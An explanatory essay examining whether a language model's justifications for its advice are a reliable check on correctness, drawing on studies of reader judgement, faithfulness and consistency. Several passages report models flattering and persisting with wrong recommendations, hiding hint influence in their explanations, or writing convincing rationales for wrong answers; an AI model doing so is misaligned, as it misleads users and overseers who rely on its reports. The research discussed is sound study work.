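# Asking a language model to justify its advice: is it a reliable check on correctness?

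## The practice and what would make it a reliable check

People who ask a language model (software that produces text in reply to a written request) for advice often have no way to verify the answer. Many of them ask for the model's reasons instead and judge whether those are sound. The habit comes from dealing with other people, as when a patient asks a surgeon why an operation is necessary or a client asks a lawyer why a case is worth fighting. A language model's reasons can be had within seconds and with almost no effort. Researchers have tested how well lay readers, physicians, forecasters and other AI systems can tell right advice from wrong by judging the reasons given for it.

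Suppose the owner of a bakery asks a model whether to sign a five-year lease on a second shop. The model recommends waiting a year. She asks why, and it replies that the lease has no break clause and that her winter takings leave too little in reserve to cover two rents. Both points sound right to her, so she turns the lease down. She has judged the reasons, but she will never know whether the second shop would have been profitable, because she did not open it. If the model had recommended signing, it could have replied that the location was rare and rents were rising, and she might have found those reasons sensible too.

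Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a similar study at Boston Consulting Group, where 72 consultants used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. In many exchanges, consultants asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify a suggestion, and it responded with more statistics and arguments for its first recommendation. When they pressed further, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but kept to the recommendation even where that was wrong. The logs record how one model, now several generations old, responded to questioning. Finding out how often such responses mislead people requires a different kind of experiment.

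The practice is fairly common. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with its model Claude from one week in January 2026. In 15.8% of them, users questioned reasoning that did not seem to hold up, and in 8.7% they checked facts. Users questioned reasoning in 13% of conversations where Claude was producing something that looked finished, such as an app or a document, and in 16.2% of the others. The figures leave out any checking that people did outside the chat, and the sample probably leans towards early adopters. Some institutions recommend the practice. Warwick Business School's *How can you trust AI* lists asking for justifications, along with cross-examination and consistency checks, among the ways to evaluate a system's understanding, but cautions that a capable system might pass them all and still be unreliable.

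### The forms a justification takes

Here, a justification means any set of reasons that a model gives for its answer. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) count an explanation or chain of reasoning displayed to the user, but not text that the model generates for its own use and keeps hidden. That distinction is right for studying readers, who can judge only what they see.

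The bakery owner received a post-hoc explanation, which the model wrote after giving its advice, so its wording cannot have influenced that advice. A model can also write such an explanation for an answer it did not produce. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave a model an image, a question and a candidate answer, and asked it to explain why this was the answer. The instructions included the line "Write as if you arrived at the answer yourself." The model produced explanations for both right and wrong candidate answers.

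A reasoning trace is the text that a model generates before its answer. A language model bases each new word on the words before it, so the trace, unlike a post-hoc explanation, can shape the answer. However, the trace doesn't necessarily include everything that shaped the answer. Some products show users the whole trace, while others show a summary, which is also generated text, and readers of the summary can't tell what it left out.

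Unlike the other forms of justification, cited sources point outside the conversation, so a reader can open the cited page and see whether it supports the claim. A reader who does not open it is again judging only plausibility. Actual replies mix these forms. A model may reason at length, answer, add two links, and then give a new explanation when the user asks why.

### Questions with an answer key and questions without one

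Readers can test some answers directly, so they need no justification and can ignore how convincing the model sounds. Cook (2025), in *Automation and Validation*, describes certificates, which are ways of verifying a calculation that take far less effort than finding the solution did. For example, it takes some searching to find the factors of 2,021 but only a moment to confirm them by multiplying 43 by 47. Formal proofs in a language such as Lean, where a computer program checks every step, do the same for long arguments.

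Many other questions have a settled answer that the reader cannot get. A parent wondering at midnight whether a dose is safe for a child may not be able to reach a pharmacist who could say. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports questions about medication doses, infant care and immigration routes, and users who said they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Such people cannot verify the reply, but someone else can, so a researcher can mark the model's answers as right or wrong and then test how well lay readers tell them apart.

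Qualitative advice is advice on what to do or think where no agreed test can show, in time to be useful, whether it was right. Anthropic's study of personal guidance counted conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, with openings such as "Should I…?", and excluded requests for objective information. These made up roughly 6% of a sample drawn from a million conversations in March and April 2026, and about three-quarters of them concerned health, careers, relationships or money. The category is broader than qualitative advice because it also includes questions about medication doses, but much of it, such as whether to take a job or move across the world, is similar to the bakery owner's question. The study leaves open what good guidance is and how to measure it.

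A person who takes the job never learns how declining it would have turned out, so even a good outcome does not show that the advice was right. Forecasts are an intermediate case because nobody can check one when the user needs it, but once the outcome is known, researchers can compare the reasons given for the forecast with what happened.

### The argument for the practice

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out an early version of the practice in Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control*. He proposed to call an action good to the extent that he would judge it good after hearing a detailed explanation of its advantages, disadvantages and alternatives. He preferred this standard to the obvious rival, what one would conclude after long and idealised reflection, because people could actually apply it. He also recognised that people would have to tell good actions from bad ones from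 explanations alone, and that AI systems would have produced those explanations because they were compelling.

Spelled out, the argument that a good justification marks right advice has four premises:

1. Wrong advice has no sound justification.
2. The reader can tell a sound justification from a merely plausible one.
3. Nobody has trained the model to produce whatever this reader accepts.
4. Right advice comes with a justification the reader will accept.

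An argument is sound when its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. A justification is plausible to a reader when that reader finds it convincing. If wrong advice never has a sound justification (premise 1) and the reader accepts only sound justifications (premise 2), then the reader never accepts wrong advice.

Premise 1 holds in arithmetic, where a conclusion that follows from true premises is itself true. Advice, however, can be bad even when every point supporting it is accurate. Everything the model told the bakery owner may have been true, but other true reasons to sign may have outweighed it. Premise 1 holds for advice only if "follows" is read strictly, so that a justification counts as sound only if nothing it leaves out would overturn the conclusion. Christiano set a similar standard when he required explanations to cover the alternatives and the evidence against.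 The strict reading makes premise 2 much harder to satisfy, because the reader must notice omissions as well as errors, and a reader without the background to answer the question will often be unable to see what is missing.

Premise 2 concerns the reader, and researchers can test it directly by showing people justifications for answers whose correctness is known and counting their mistakes. Premise 3 concerns where the justifications come from. It matters because people who can usually spot bad reasons may fail when someone is trying to get bad reasons past them. A shopkeeper who knows the usual flaws in forged banknotes does well until the forgers learn which flaws shopkeepers look for. Christiano compared the reader to a consumer relying on finance professionals who care about neither the consumer nor the truth, and who adapt to whatever earns a reward. Reinforcement learning from human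 feedback (RLHF), the common method of training a model towards outputs that people rate highly, puts premise 3 in doubt because the raters are also readers, and they reward what seems good to them.

The fourth premise guards against the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice. A reader who rejected everything would never accept a wrong answer, but would also get no use from the model. Correct advice can fail to convince in at least two ways. The model may give a faulty explanation for a correct answer, so that a careful reader has good reason to reject it and misses out on good advice. Or the real reasons may be too unfamiliar for the reader to follow. Christiano asked whether there is "an inherent gap" between the conclusions a system can reach and those it can convincingly justify to someone else. If the gap is wide, a reader who insists on a convincing justification will reject the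 advice that would make a capable model most worth consulting.

### Counting the two kinds of error

Each premise after the first probably has exceptions, but judging an answer by its justification can still be useful, just as a medical test can be useful even though it misses some illnesses and raises some false alarms. The check is reliable, for a given reader and kind of question, to the extent that the reader often accepts right answers and rarely accepts wrong ones. Judging a wrong answer to be right is a false acceptance, and judging a right answer to be wrong is a false rejection.

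No5's *What Counsel Cannot Verify* (2026), an article for lawyers, points out that a model's average accuracy over many outputs does not show whether a particular output is sound. The reader wants to know about one answer, so asking for a justification is a useful check only if the result changes the probability that this answer is right.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the movement. In its odds form it reads:

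odds that the answer is right, after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and 90% is odds of 9 to 1. The likelihood ratio of a reader's verdict is how many times likelier that verdict is when the answer is right than when it is wrong. If a reader accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, each acceptance has a ratio of 80/40, or 2, and doubles the odds that the answer is right. Each rejection has a ratio of 20/60, or one third, and cuts the odds to a third of what they were. A verdict with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so it carries no information, however much thought the reader gave it.

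Suppose this reader receives 100 answers from a model that is right half the time, then 100 from a model that is right nine times in ten. A second reader gets the same answers and accepts them all.

| | Model right on 50 of 100 | Model right on 90 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers she accepts | 40 | 72 |
| Right answers she rejects (false rejections) | 10 | 18 |
| Wrong answers she accepts (false acceptances) | 20 | 4 |
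| Wrong answers she rejects | 30 | 6 |
| Share of her accepted answers that are right | 67% | 95% |
| Share of her rejected answers that are right | 25% | 75% |
| Her correct verdicts | 70 | 78 |
| Correct verdicts of the reader who accepts everything | 50 | 90 |

With the better model, the second reader scores 90% without checking anything, so the score reflects only the model's accuracy. The reader who does some checking scores 12 points lower, because most of the answers are right and she wrongly rejects 18 of them. Zhu and colleagues use the same 90% case to explain why a reader's overall accuracy is a poor measure of a justification.

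She may still have good reason to continue, since she catches six of the ten wrong answers and the other reader catches none. But she also rejects 18 correct answers, while he rejects none, so she does better than he does only if accepting a wrong answer is more than three times as bad as rejecting a correct one. That is probably true for a drug dose but surely not for a film recommendation.

The right-hand column shows that when the model is right 90% of the time, three-quarters of the answers this reader rejects are correct. Her dissatisfaction with a justification is therefore a reason to look further, but only a weak reason to believe the answer is wrong. When the model is right 50% of the time, her approval raises the probability that an answer is correct only to 67%. Raising it from 50% to 95% in one step would require a likelihood ratio of 19, which a reader would achieve by, for example,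 accepting 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones.

A high ratio may not be due to the justification, since the reader may already know the subject. Zhu and colleagues therefore compare verdicts on answers with and without a justification. They use the term "error verifiability" for how well a justification lets a reader judge whether an answer is correct. Their balanced score gives wrong answers as much weight as right ones, so a reader gains nothing by always agreeing with a model that is usually right.

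### Discrimination and willingness to accept

The likelihood ratio of an acceptance depends on how well the reader tells right answers from wrong ones and how readily she accepts an answer. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, measures the two separately. In the model that *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes, an observer reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold. When a reader judges advice, the evidence is how convinced she is by the answer and its justification, and she accepts the answer if her conviction passes her threshold. Right answers tend to be more convincing than wrong ones, but the two overlap in how convincing they are.

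Call the share of right answers she accepts her hit rate, and the share of wrong answers she accepts her false-alarm rate. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced d-prime, and the acceptance threshold, or criterion, c, are then:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is about 0.25 and z(80%) is about 0.84, while z(40%) is about −0.25 and z(20%) is about −0.84. d′ measures how far apart the two groups of answers lie in the reader's mind, and it is zero when she cannot tell them apart. The criterion c measures where her threshold sits relative to the midpoint between the groups, and it is positive when she is strict and negative when she is lenient.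 Someone who accepts 99% of right answers and 99% of wrong ones has a d′ of 0 and a c of about −2.3. The formulas assume that both groups form bell curves of equal width. If they do not, a change in her threshold can look like a change in her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose the reader in the table first saw the answers without justifications, and accepted 60% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. With justifications attached, she accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones.

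| | Answer alone | Answer with justification |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 40% |
| d′ | 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09 | 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09 |
| c | +0.29 | −0.29 |
| Likelihood ratio of an acceptance | 3 | 2 |
| Correct verdicts, model right on 50 of 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Correct verdicts, model right on 90 of 100 | 62 | 78 |

The justifications have made her more willing to accept both correct and incorrect advice, but no better at telling them apart. Her false acceptances double, and the likelihood ratio of an acceptance falls from 3 to 2, so each acceptance is weaker evidence that the advice is correct. Yet with the 90% model her score rises by 16 points. An experimenter who looked only at the score would report that the justifications had improved her judgement, when any encouragement to accept more often could have had the same effect. If the justifications had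 really improved her judgement, for example by raising her hit rate to 80% while leaving her false-alarm rate at 20%, d′ would have risen to 1.68 and the likelihood ratio to 4.

Cai and colleagues found much the same pattern in 14 AI judges. When plausible explanations accompanied the answers, the judges' average threshold dropped by 0.39 to 0.45, with no clear change in average d′.

A lower threshold for accepting advice can improve people's results. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the same two measures to people who received AI advice, mostly without explanations, on tasks such as judging skin lesions and detecting faked videos. When correct advice contradicted a person's own judgement, people adopted it 34% of the time. When the advice was wrong and their own answer was correct, they kept their answer 80% of the time, which makes a false-alarm rate of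 20%. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, so people were poor at telling correct advice from wrong advice and reluctant to accept either, although the advice was right in 77% of all cases. Berger and colleagues show that when the AI is more accurate than the person, people do better by accepting more of its advice, even if they get no better at telling when it is right. A justification that persuades them to do so can therefore improve their results even if the justification is false. The same justification attached to a poor adviser's answers would make their results worse, and people could not tell from feeling convinced which adviser they had.

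Calculating any of these quantities requires knowing which answers were right, so most experiments on the practice use questions with an answer key and give them to readers who do not have it. In the bakery owner's case, nobody knows how often the model is right about second shops, so her starting odds are unknown. Nobody has measured how often she accepts good or bad advice about them, so her hit rate and the likelihood ratio are also unknown.

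## Plausible, sound, faithful and correct: four properties that come apart

A reader who asks for reasons wants to know whether the answer is correct, but she can directly observe only whether the reasons convince her. An answer is correct if it matches the facts or, for a recommendation, if following it is the better choice. A justification's plausibility depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a patient while a doctor spots the flaw in it. Soundness depends only on the argument. A justification is faithful if it reports what led the model to its answer, whether or not those reasons were good.

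A right answer can come with a flawed argument. A model asked to simplify 16/64 might strike out the two sixes and answer 1/4. That is correct, but striking out the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, and the right answer there is 1/2.

A wrong answer can come with a plausible argument. A model might call 221 a prime number because it is odd, does not end in 5 and is not divisible by 3, 7 or 11. Those reasons are all true, and a reader in a hurry would probably accept the conclusion, but 221 is 13 × 17.

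A model can also explain a wrong answer faithfully. Suppose it reads 03/04 on a British invoice as 4 March, and tells the customer to pay by then because that is the date on the invoice. This is how it reached its answer, but the payment is due on 3 April.

Finally, a correct answer can have a sound justification that played no part in producing it. For example, a pupil might ask whether 1,517 is prime and add that her teacher thinks it isn't. The model answers that it isn't prime and explains that 37 × 41 = 1,517. The multiplication proves the answer, but the model gave that answer because of the teacher's opinion and would otherwise have said that 1,517 is prime.

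### Can wrong advice have a sound justification?

Premise 1, that wrong advice has no sound justification, holds for deductive arguments, including those in arithmetic, because a sound deductive argument cannot have a false conclusion. This is why a computer-checked proof can settle a question.

Most advice rests on inductive arguments, whose premises make a conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. Suppose a 25-year-old with a normal heart tracing has chest pain the day after moving furniture, and that the cause is a strained muscle in 98 of 100 such patients. A model that diagnoses a strained muscle on these grounds is reasoning well, but it is wrong about two of the hundred patients and gives them the same justification as the other 98. A reader who never mistakes a weak argument for a strong one would accept it all hundred times. Within this group, her acceptance has a likelihood ratio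 of 1, because she is as likely to accept a wrong diagnosis as a right one. She can still tell this argument from one that would be right only half the time, but judging the argument cannot make her more than 98% sure of the diagnosis.

Premise 1 therefore fails for inductive arguments, and how much this matters depends on how strong the available evidence can be. It matters little for the patient with chest pain. It probably matters much more for the bakery owner, since the best evidence about a second shop may favour the right choice only slightly more often than the wrong one, and two incompatible recommendations can each have good support. The premise holds under the strict reading of soundness, which requires that nothing left out would overturn the conclusion. But then neither she nor the model can check whether the justification is sound, because it may leave out next winter's takings,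 which neither can know.

### Right answers with flawed reasoning

Even in deduction, an unsound argument can have a true conclusion. Cancelling the 6s in 16/64, for example, is invalid but gives the right answer, 1/4. Language models give correct answers with flawed arguments quite often. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), people checked the reasoning behind 117 correct final answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems and found it sound in 49.6% of cases. Thirteen of those answers were to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad itself, and none of the thirteen had sound reasoning. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) classes the reasoning behind 50% to 69% of three small models' correct answers as flawed. These shares depend on how strict the standard is, and today's leading models would surely do better on the same problems. But a reader who rejected every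 answer with flawed reasoning, by standards like these, would have rejected about half or more of these models' correct answers.

*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) describes how models can reach a right answer through bad reasoning. On true-or-false questions, they sometimes guess correctly and then write faulty steps. On multiple-choice questions, a slightly wrong calculation can still be closest to the right option, and if the right option is "something else", any result that matches none of the other options leads to it. Requests for advice often have only a few possible answers too. "Should I sign the lease?" has two, so a model that reasons badly will still be right some of the time.

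Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) give figures for both directions in *Reasoning Jury*. They had Nemotron 3 Super, an Nvidia model, attempt each of the 30 problems of a 2026 mathematics competition 64 times. The answers are whole numbers, so they were easy to mark right or wrong. A jury of other AI models then read each of the 1,920 reasoning traces and listed its defects.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
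|---|---|---|
| Jury found no defect | 1,031 | 12 |
| Jury found at least one defect | 505 | 372 |
| Total | 1,536 | 384 |

The jury passed 67% of the traces that led to right answers and 3% of those that led to wrong ones. Its approval therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 21 and raises the chance that the answer is right from 80% to 99%. Its disapproval is much weaker evidence, since 58% of the 877 traces in which it found a defect had reached the right answer. The severity of the defects is also informative. Traces with wrong answers averaged 2.31 defects that the jury called fatal, compared with 0.17 for traces with right answers.

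So premise 1 is close to true in competition mathematics, where nearly every wrong answer had a visible fault in the reasoning behind it. This result may not apply as well to other readers, because the jurors could attempt the problems themselves and may have noticed some wrong answers without relying on the trace. Also, nobody checked whether the defects they listed were real. A similar jury found 75% of the faulty steps that people had marked in a separate set of solutions.

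### How faithful justifications are

The usual test of faithfulness is to plant a cue, such as a hint at one of the options, and see whether it changes the model's answer. If it does, a faithful justification should mention it. Young (2026) recounts the early history in *Lie to Me*. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that suggested answers and similar cues swayed models whose written reasoning never mentioned them. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut short or corrupted the reasoning of Claude models and found that how much the final answer depended on that reasoning varied greatly by task. Both studies used models that wrote out their reasoning when prompted to. Chen and colleagues later tested models specially trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

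Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of hint. The models acknowledged the hints that had changed their answers between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. For hints that play on a model's tendency to agree with the user, the figure was 53.9%. The exact percentages are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces acknowledged the hint but only 28.6% of the answers did, so a user who sees only the answer will often miss the acknowledgment.

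Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, studied only the output that users see. They asked eleven frontier models factual questions, included a user's suggested answer, and told the models to end with a line naming any supplied information they had relied on. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer after seeing it but in at most one of four attempts without it. Nine models named only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini named 71% of them, but it also named 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference, so it was only 1.1 times as likely to name a suggestion that had influenced it as one that had not. For GPT-5.5 the rates were 55% and 23%, a ratio of 2.4.

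Training can make models better at reporting whether a suggestion influenced their answer. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on examples whose last line correctly stated whether the suggestion had mattered. The models then averaged 85% to 90% across cases where it had mattered and cases where it had not. Guessing scores 50%, and the best frontier model, without this training, scored 66%. When the researchers instead trained a model to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning trace, it did so there, but its final answers still reported the influence no better than guessing.

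Models are less likely to follow a hint without mentioning it when the hint takes some work to use. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compares simple and complex hints in eleven models. Every model sometimes followed a simple hint without mentioning it, though some did so about ten times as often as others. With complex hints, all but one model (Qwen3.5-122B) did this little more often than expected by chance. When a model has to work something out in its trace, people can read the working. This is reassuring for long calculations, but less so for a recommendation that the model could have made without any working.

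Most of these experiments examine what influenced an answer the model has just given. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tests explanations of mistakes. Six frontier models judged which answers a seventeen-year-old had written, learned the truth and then had to explain their reasoning. A model blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. The models readily criticised themselves, but the one that described its bias most fluently was also the most affected by it.

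People are not very good at identifying the reasons for their choices either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, yet none of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often work out why they did something much as an onlooker would, by thinking of a likely cause. Zhou and colleagues make a similar comparison, noting that a model has to infer what its answer depended on.

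### Does a justification have to be faithful to be useful?

Asking a model for its reasons can be useful even if the reasons it states are often not its real ones, because people can still check them. Herrewijnen and colleagues come close to rejecting such explanations when they write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", but they also recommend treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. An argument can be sound even if the model produced it after reaching its answer. For example, if a model says that 1,517 is not prime because it equals 37 × 41, a pupil can confirm this by multiplying.

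Whether faithfulness matters depends on how the reader uses the justification. If she can verify every premise and see that the conclusion follows, she doesn't need to trust the model, and it makes no difference where the argument came from. If she takes the justification as testimony, faithfulness matters a great deal. For example, a patient who reads that a model compared his symptoms with three possible diseases is relying on it having done so. If the model chose one of them only because he had already suggested it, he will mistake a repetition of his own guess for a second opinion. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model's agreement adds evidence only if the model would have given the same answer without the suggestion.

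Most readers do some of each. The bakery owner can open the lease and confirm that it has no break clause, but she can't confirm that the model weighed the reasons for signing before advising against it, or that it would have mentioned them if they had been stronger. This is a serious problem for an inductive argument, because the strength of the evidence depends on how the model selected it. If the model settled on an answer first and then looked for support, it could probably have found support for the opposite answer too, as the model in Cai and colleagues' experiment did when it explained both right and wrong candidate answers. Its points may all be true and still be poor evidence that waiting is better than signing.

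An answer can be reliable even if the model produced it before its reasons. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A model that has to respond without a reasoning trace will answer that the theorem is true, almost certainly without going through the proof. It probably gives that answer because the texts it learned from state this, and because its training favoured answers that resemble those of truthful sources. Any justification it then writes is a post-hoc explanation. Most people who know that the theorem is true haven't read the proof either, and a model can draw on the judgements of far more people than any one person could consult.

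If the model's sketch of the proof turns out to be nonsense, the reader still has little reason to doubt the theorem. She has learned that the model cannot explain the proof, but she believed the answer because people have settled the question and written about it widely. On a question that few people have written about, or that most have got wrong, a model that draws its answer from what people have written will be much less reliable, and its justification may read just as well.

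### Whether bad reasons go with wrong answers

In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) distinguish internal from external faithfulness. Internal faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its answer. External faithfulness is how well the explanation's correctness predicts the answer's correctness. A reader deciding whether to follow advice needs external faithfulness. She must also be able to recognise a bad explanation, which is why Zhu and colleagues' measure of error verifiability includes the reader's verdict.

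Reasoning with high internal faithfulness can still lead to a wrong answer. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured how much each step of a model's reasoning depended on the earlier steps that logically supported it, and how much it depended on other earlier text. On mathematical and multi-step questions, the model was more uncertain of its answer when its reasoning was less faithful by this measure, but faithfulness was only weakly or inconsistently linked to whether the answer was correct.

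Evidence for external faithfulness goes back to Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*. They had GPT-3 and related models answer questions about short texts and explain their answers, then judged whether each explanation was factual (it agreed with the text) and consistent (the answer followed from it). On one set of 250 difficult questions, accepting only the answers with factual explanations would have judged 80% of the answers correctly, compared with 68% for accepting only those with consistent explanations and 62% for accepting every answer. On simple artificial puzzles, Ye and Durrett discarded answers with non-factual explanations and took the model's next suggestion, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%.

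Two of their examples show why this is less helpful to an ordinary reader than it sounds. In one, the model gave George Atzerodt's birth year as 1835 and Andrew Johnson's as 1808, then answered that Atzerodt was older. Anyone can see the inconsistency. In the other, it attributed the figure 64 to a manga series when the text gave 24 for that series and 64 for another. Nothing in that explanation looks wrong, and only a reader who checks the text will find the mistake. Factuality was the better guide to whether an answer was right, but a reader without the source can't check it.

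Elbakian and Carton found a similar pattern in GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which had to quote the passages that supported their answers. They scored the quotations from 0 to 1 by how well they matched passages that human annotators had chosen. For GPT-4 on scientific claims, the average score was 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.11 when it was wrong. The wrong answers usually came with irrelevant passages added to the relevant ones. But on health questions, the scores were 0.37 for right answers and 0.29 for wrong ones, too close to be much use in telling them apart. External faithfulness appears to vary with the subject, so a reader would have to know which kind of subject she was asking about.

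Stronger models have not removed the difference between what is easy to check and what is informative. For Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, 38 models answered 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage that looked relevant. An AI judge with access to the worked solutions marked the responses. These are the results when the prompt asked for an explanation:

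| | Without the irrelevant passage | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Reasoning matches the worked solution | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Answer follows from the reasoning given | 85.9% | 84.6% |
| Response contains an explanation | 93.2% | 92.4% |

The passage reduced the models' correct answers by about a fifth, yet the answers followed from the stated reasoning almost as often as before. A reader who checked only whether the answers followed from the reasoning would have seen little change. Akimitsu concludes that the passage misled the models' reasoning and that the models reported that reasoning faithfully. That is plausible, but the scores would have been the same if the models had written the reasoning to fit their answers.

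Asking for an explanation did raise the share of correct answers by about six percentage points, with or without the irrelevant passage. The request was part of the original question, so a user who asks for reasons only after getting the answer cannot count on this gain.

### Looking for contradictions

A reader who can't check the facts can still question the model further and look for contradictions. A strict contradiction is stronger evidence than most of what she might notice, because it proves that at least one answer is false. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which frontier models, without any planted cue, sometimes answered yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" A reader with no reason to prefer either answer should give the first at most a 50% chance of being right.

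Contradictions in ordinary advice are usually less clear-cut than this. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich that contains bacon, in Casablanca. It said yes, and explained that people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. Asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it said no. The second answer contradicts the explanation for the first, but the answer key marks the first as correct, so a reader who rejected it because of the contradiction would have rejected a correct answer. Across the study's yes-or-no questions, when people used explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to predict the model's other answers, they were right about 80% of the time. An explanation's plausibility had no bearing on how well it predicted those answers.

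In *Cross-Examiner*, Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) built a system to generate follow-up questions, which are hard to write well. It breaks the original question and the model's explanation into short statements, finds related ones, and turns them into a yes-or-no question with an expected answer. In one case, a model had to say who was giving at a charity dinner. It wrote that one guest was giving because they were donating items, but then named another guest, who was handing out flyers. The system asked whether donating items implies giving. In the best version of the system, 45% of the questions earned full marks from at least two of three annotators, meaning that they could reveal a contradiction and had the right expected answer. Villa and colleagues did not test whether models that contradicted themselves were more often wrong.

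Consistent answers are weak evidence of correctness. Akimitsu gave each model each economics problem five times in separate conversations. Adding an irrelevant passage made many more answers wrong but left them about as consistent across the five attempts. Models without a reasoning mode became slightly more consistent, repeating the same wrong answer. The experiment used a setting that keeps random variation low, so users of an ordinary chat product might see their answers vary more.

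Even when a model reverses its answer, comparing its two justifications may not show which answer to believe. According to *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), when models gave opposite answers to the same question, the reasoning in the two responses was 96% as similar as when they gave the same answer twice. Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed with its answer, citing specific facts in one response and expressing a lack of knowledge in the other.

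## Readers who cannot check the answer themselves

Premise 2 holds that the reader can tell a sound justification from a merely plausible one. The hardest case for this premise is a reader who cannot solve the problem, does not know the subject and cannot look up the answer, so she has little besides the justification to judge by. Researchers can imitate her situation by giving participants questions that are too hard for them.

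### Exam problems beyond the reader's ability

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the JEE Advanced, a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had studied these subjects but probably could not solve the problems themselves. Each participant judged whether each of eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was correct. Four of the answers were. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct verdict, so they had a reason to read carefully.

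Palod and colleagues put 25 people in each of five groups, and each group saw the answers in a different form:

- the answer alone
- the answer with DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of that trace, which another model wrote
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, from a model with instructions to explain why the answer was correct, whether or not it was
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not

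| | Right answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were right (precision) | Correct verdicts (accuracy) | Likelihood ratio of an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 1.14 |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 51.0% | 55.4% | 56.2% | 1.24 |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58.0% | 56.2% | 58.3% | 1.28 |
| Full reasoning trace | 76.0% | 54.0% | 57.9% | 60.4% | 1.38 |
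| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 59.1% | 60.4% | 1.45 |

The likelihood ratios follow from the precision figures. Half of the answers were right, so the odds before any verdict were 1 to 1, and the odds after an acceptance equal the likelihood ratio. In the group that saw the answer alone, 53.3% of the accepted answers were right and 46.7% were wrong, which gives 53.3/46.7, or 1.14. (The paper's own tables differ by about a percentage point in places, so dividing the first column by the second gives slightly different ratios.)

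All of these ratios are small. If a model is right half the time, a reader who accepts its answer after a one-sided explanation can be 56% sure it is right, compared with 53% if she had seen only the answer. If the model is right nine times in ten and the ratios stay the same, the figures are 92% and 91%. But the ratios might change, because a better model's remaining mistakes may be harder to notice.

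### Whether the explanations informed the readers

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided explanation made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support "persuasive" better than "not informative". These justifications did make people readier to accept answers, since the signal-detection criterion c was about −0.2 for people who saw the answer alone and about −0.4 for those who saw a trace or a one-sided explanation. But d′, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, was higher too. It was about 0.2 for the answer alone, a little under 0.5 for the one-sided explanation, and between 0.5 and 0.6 for both the trace and the two-sided explanation.

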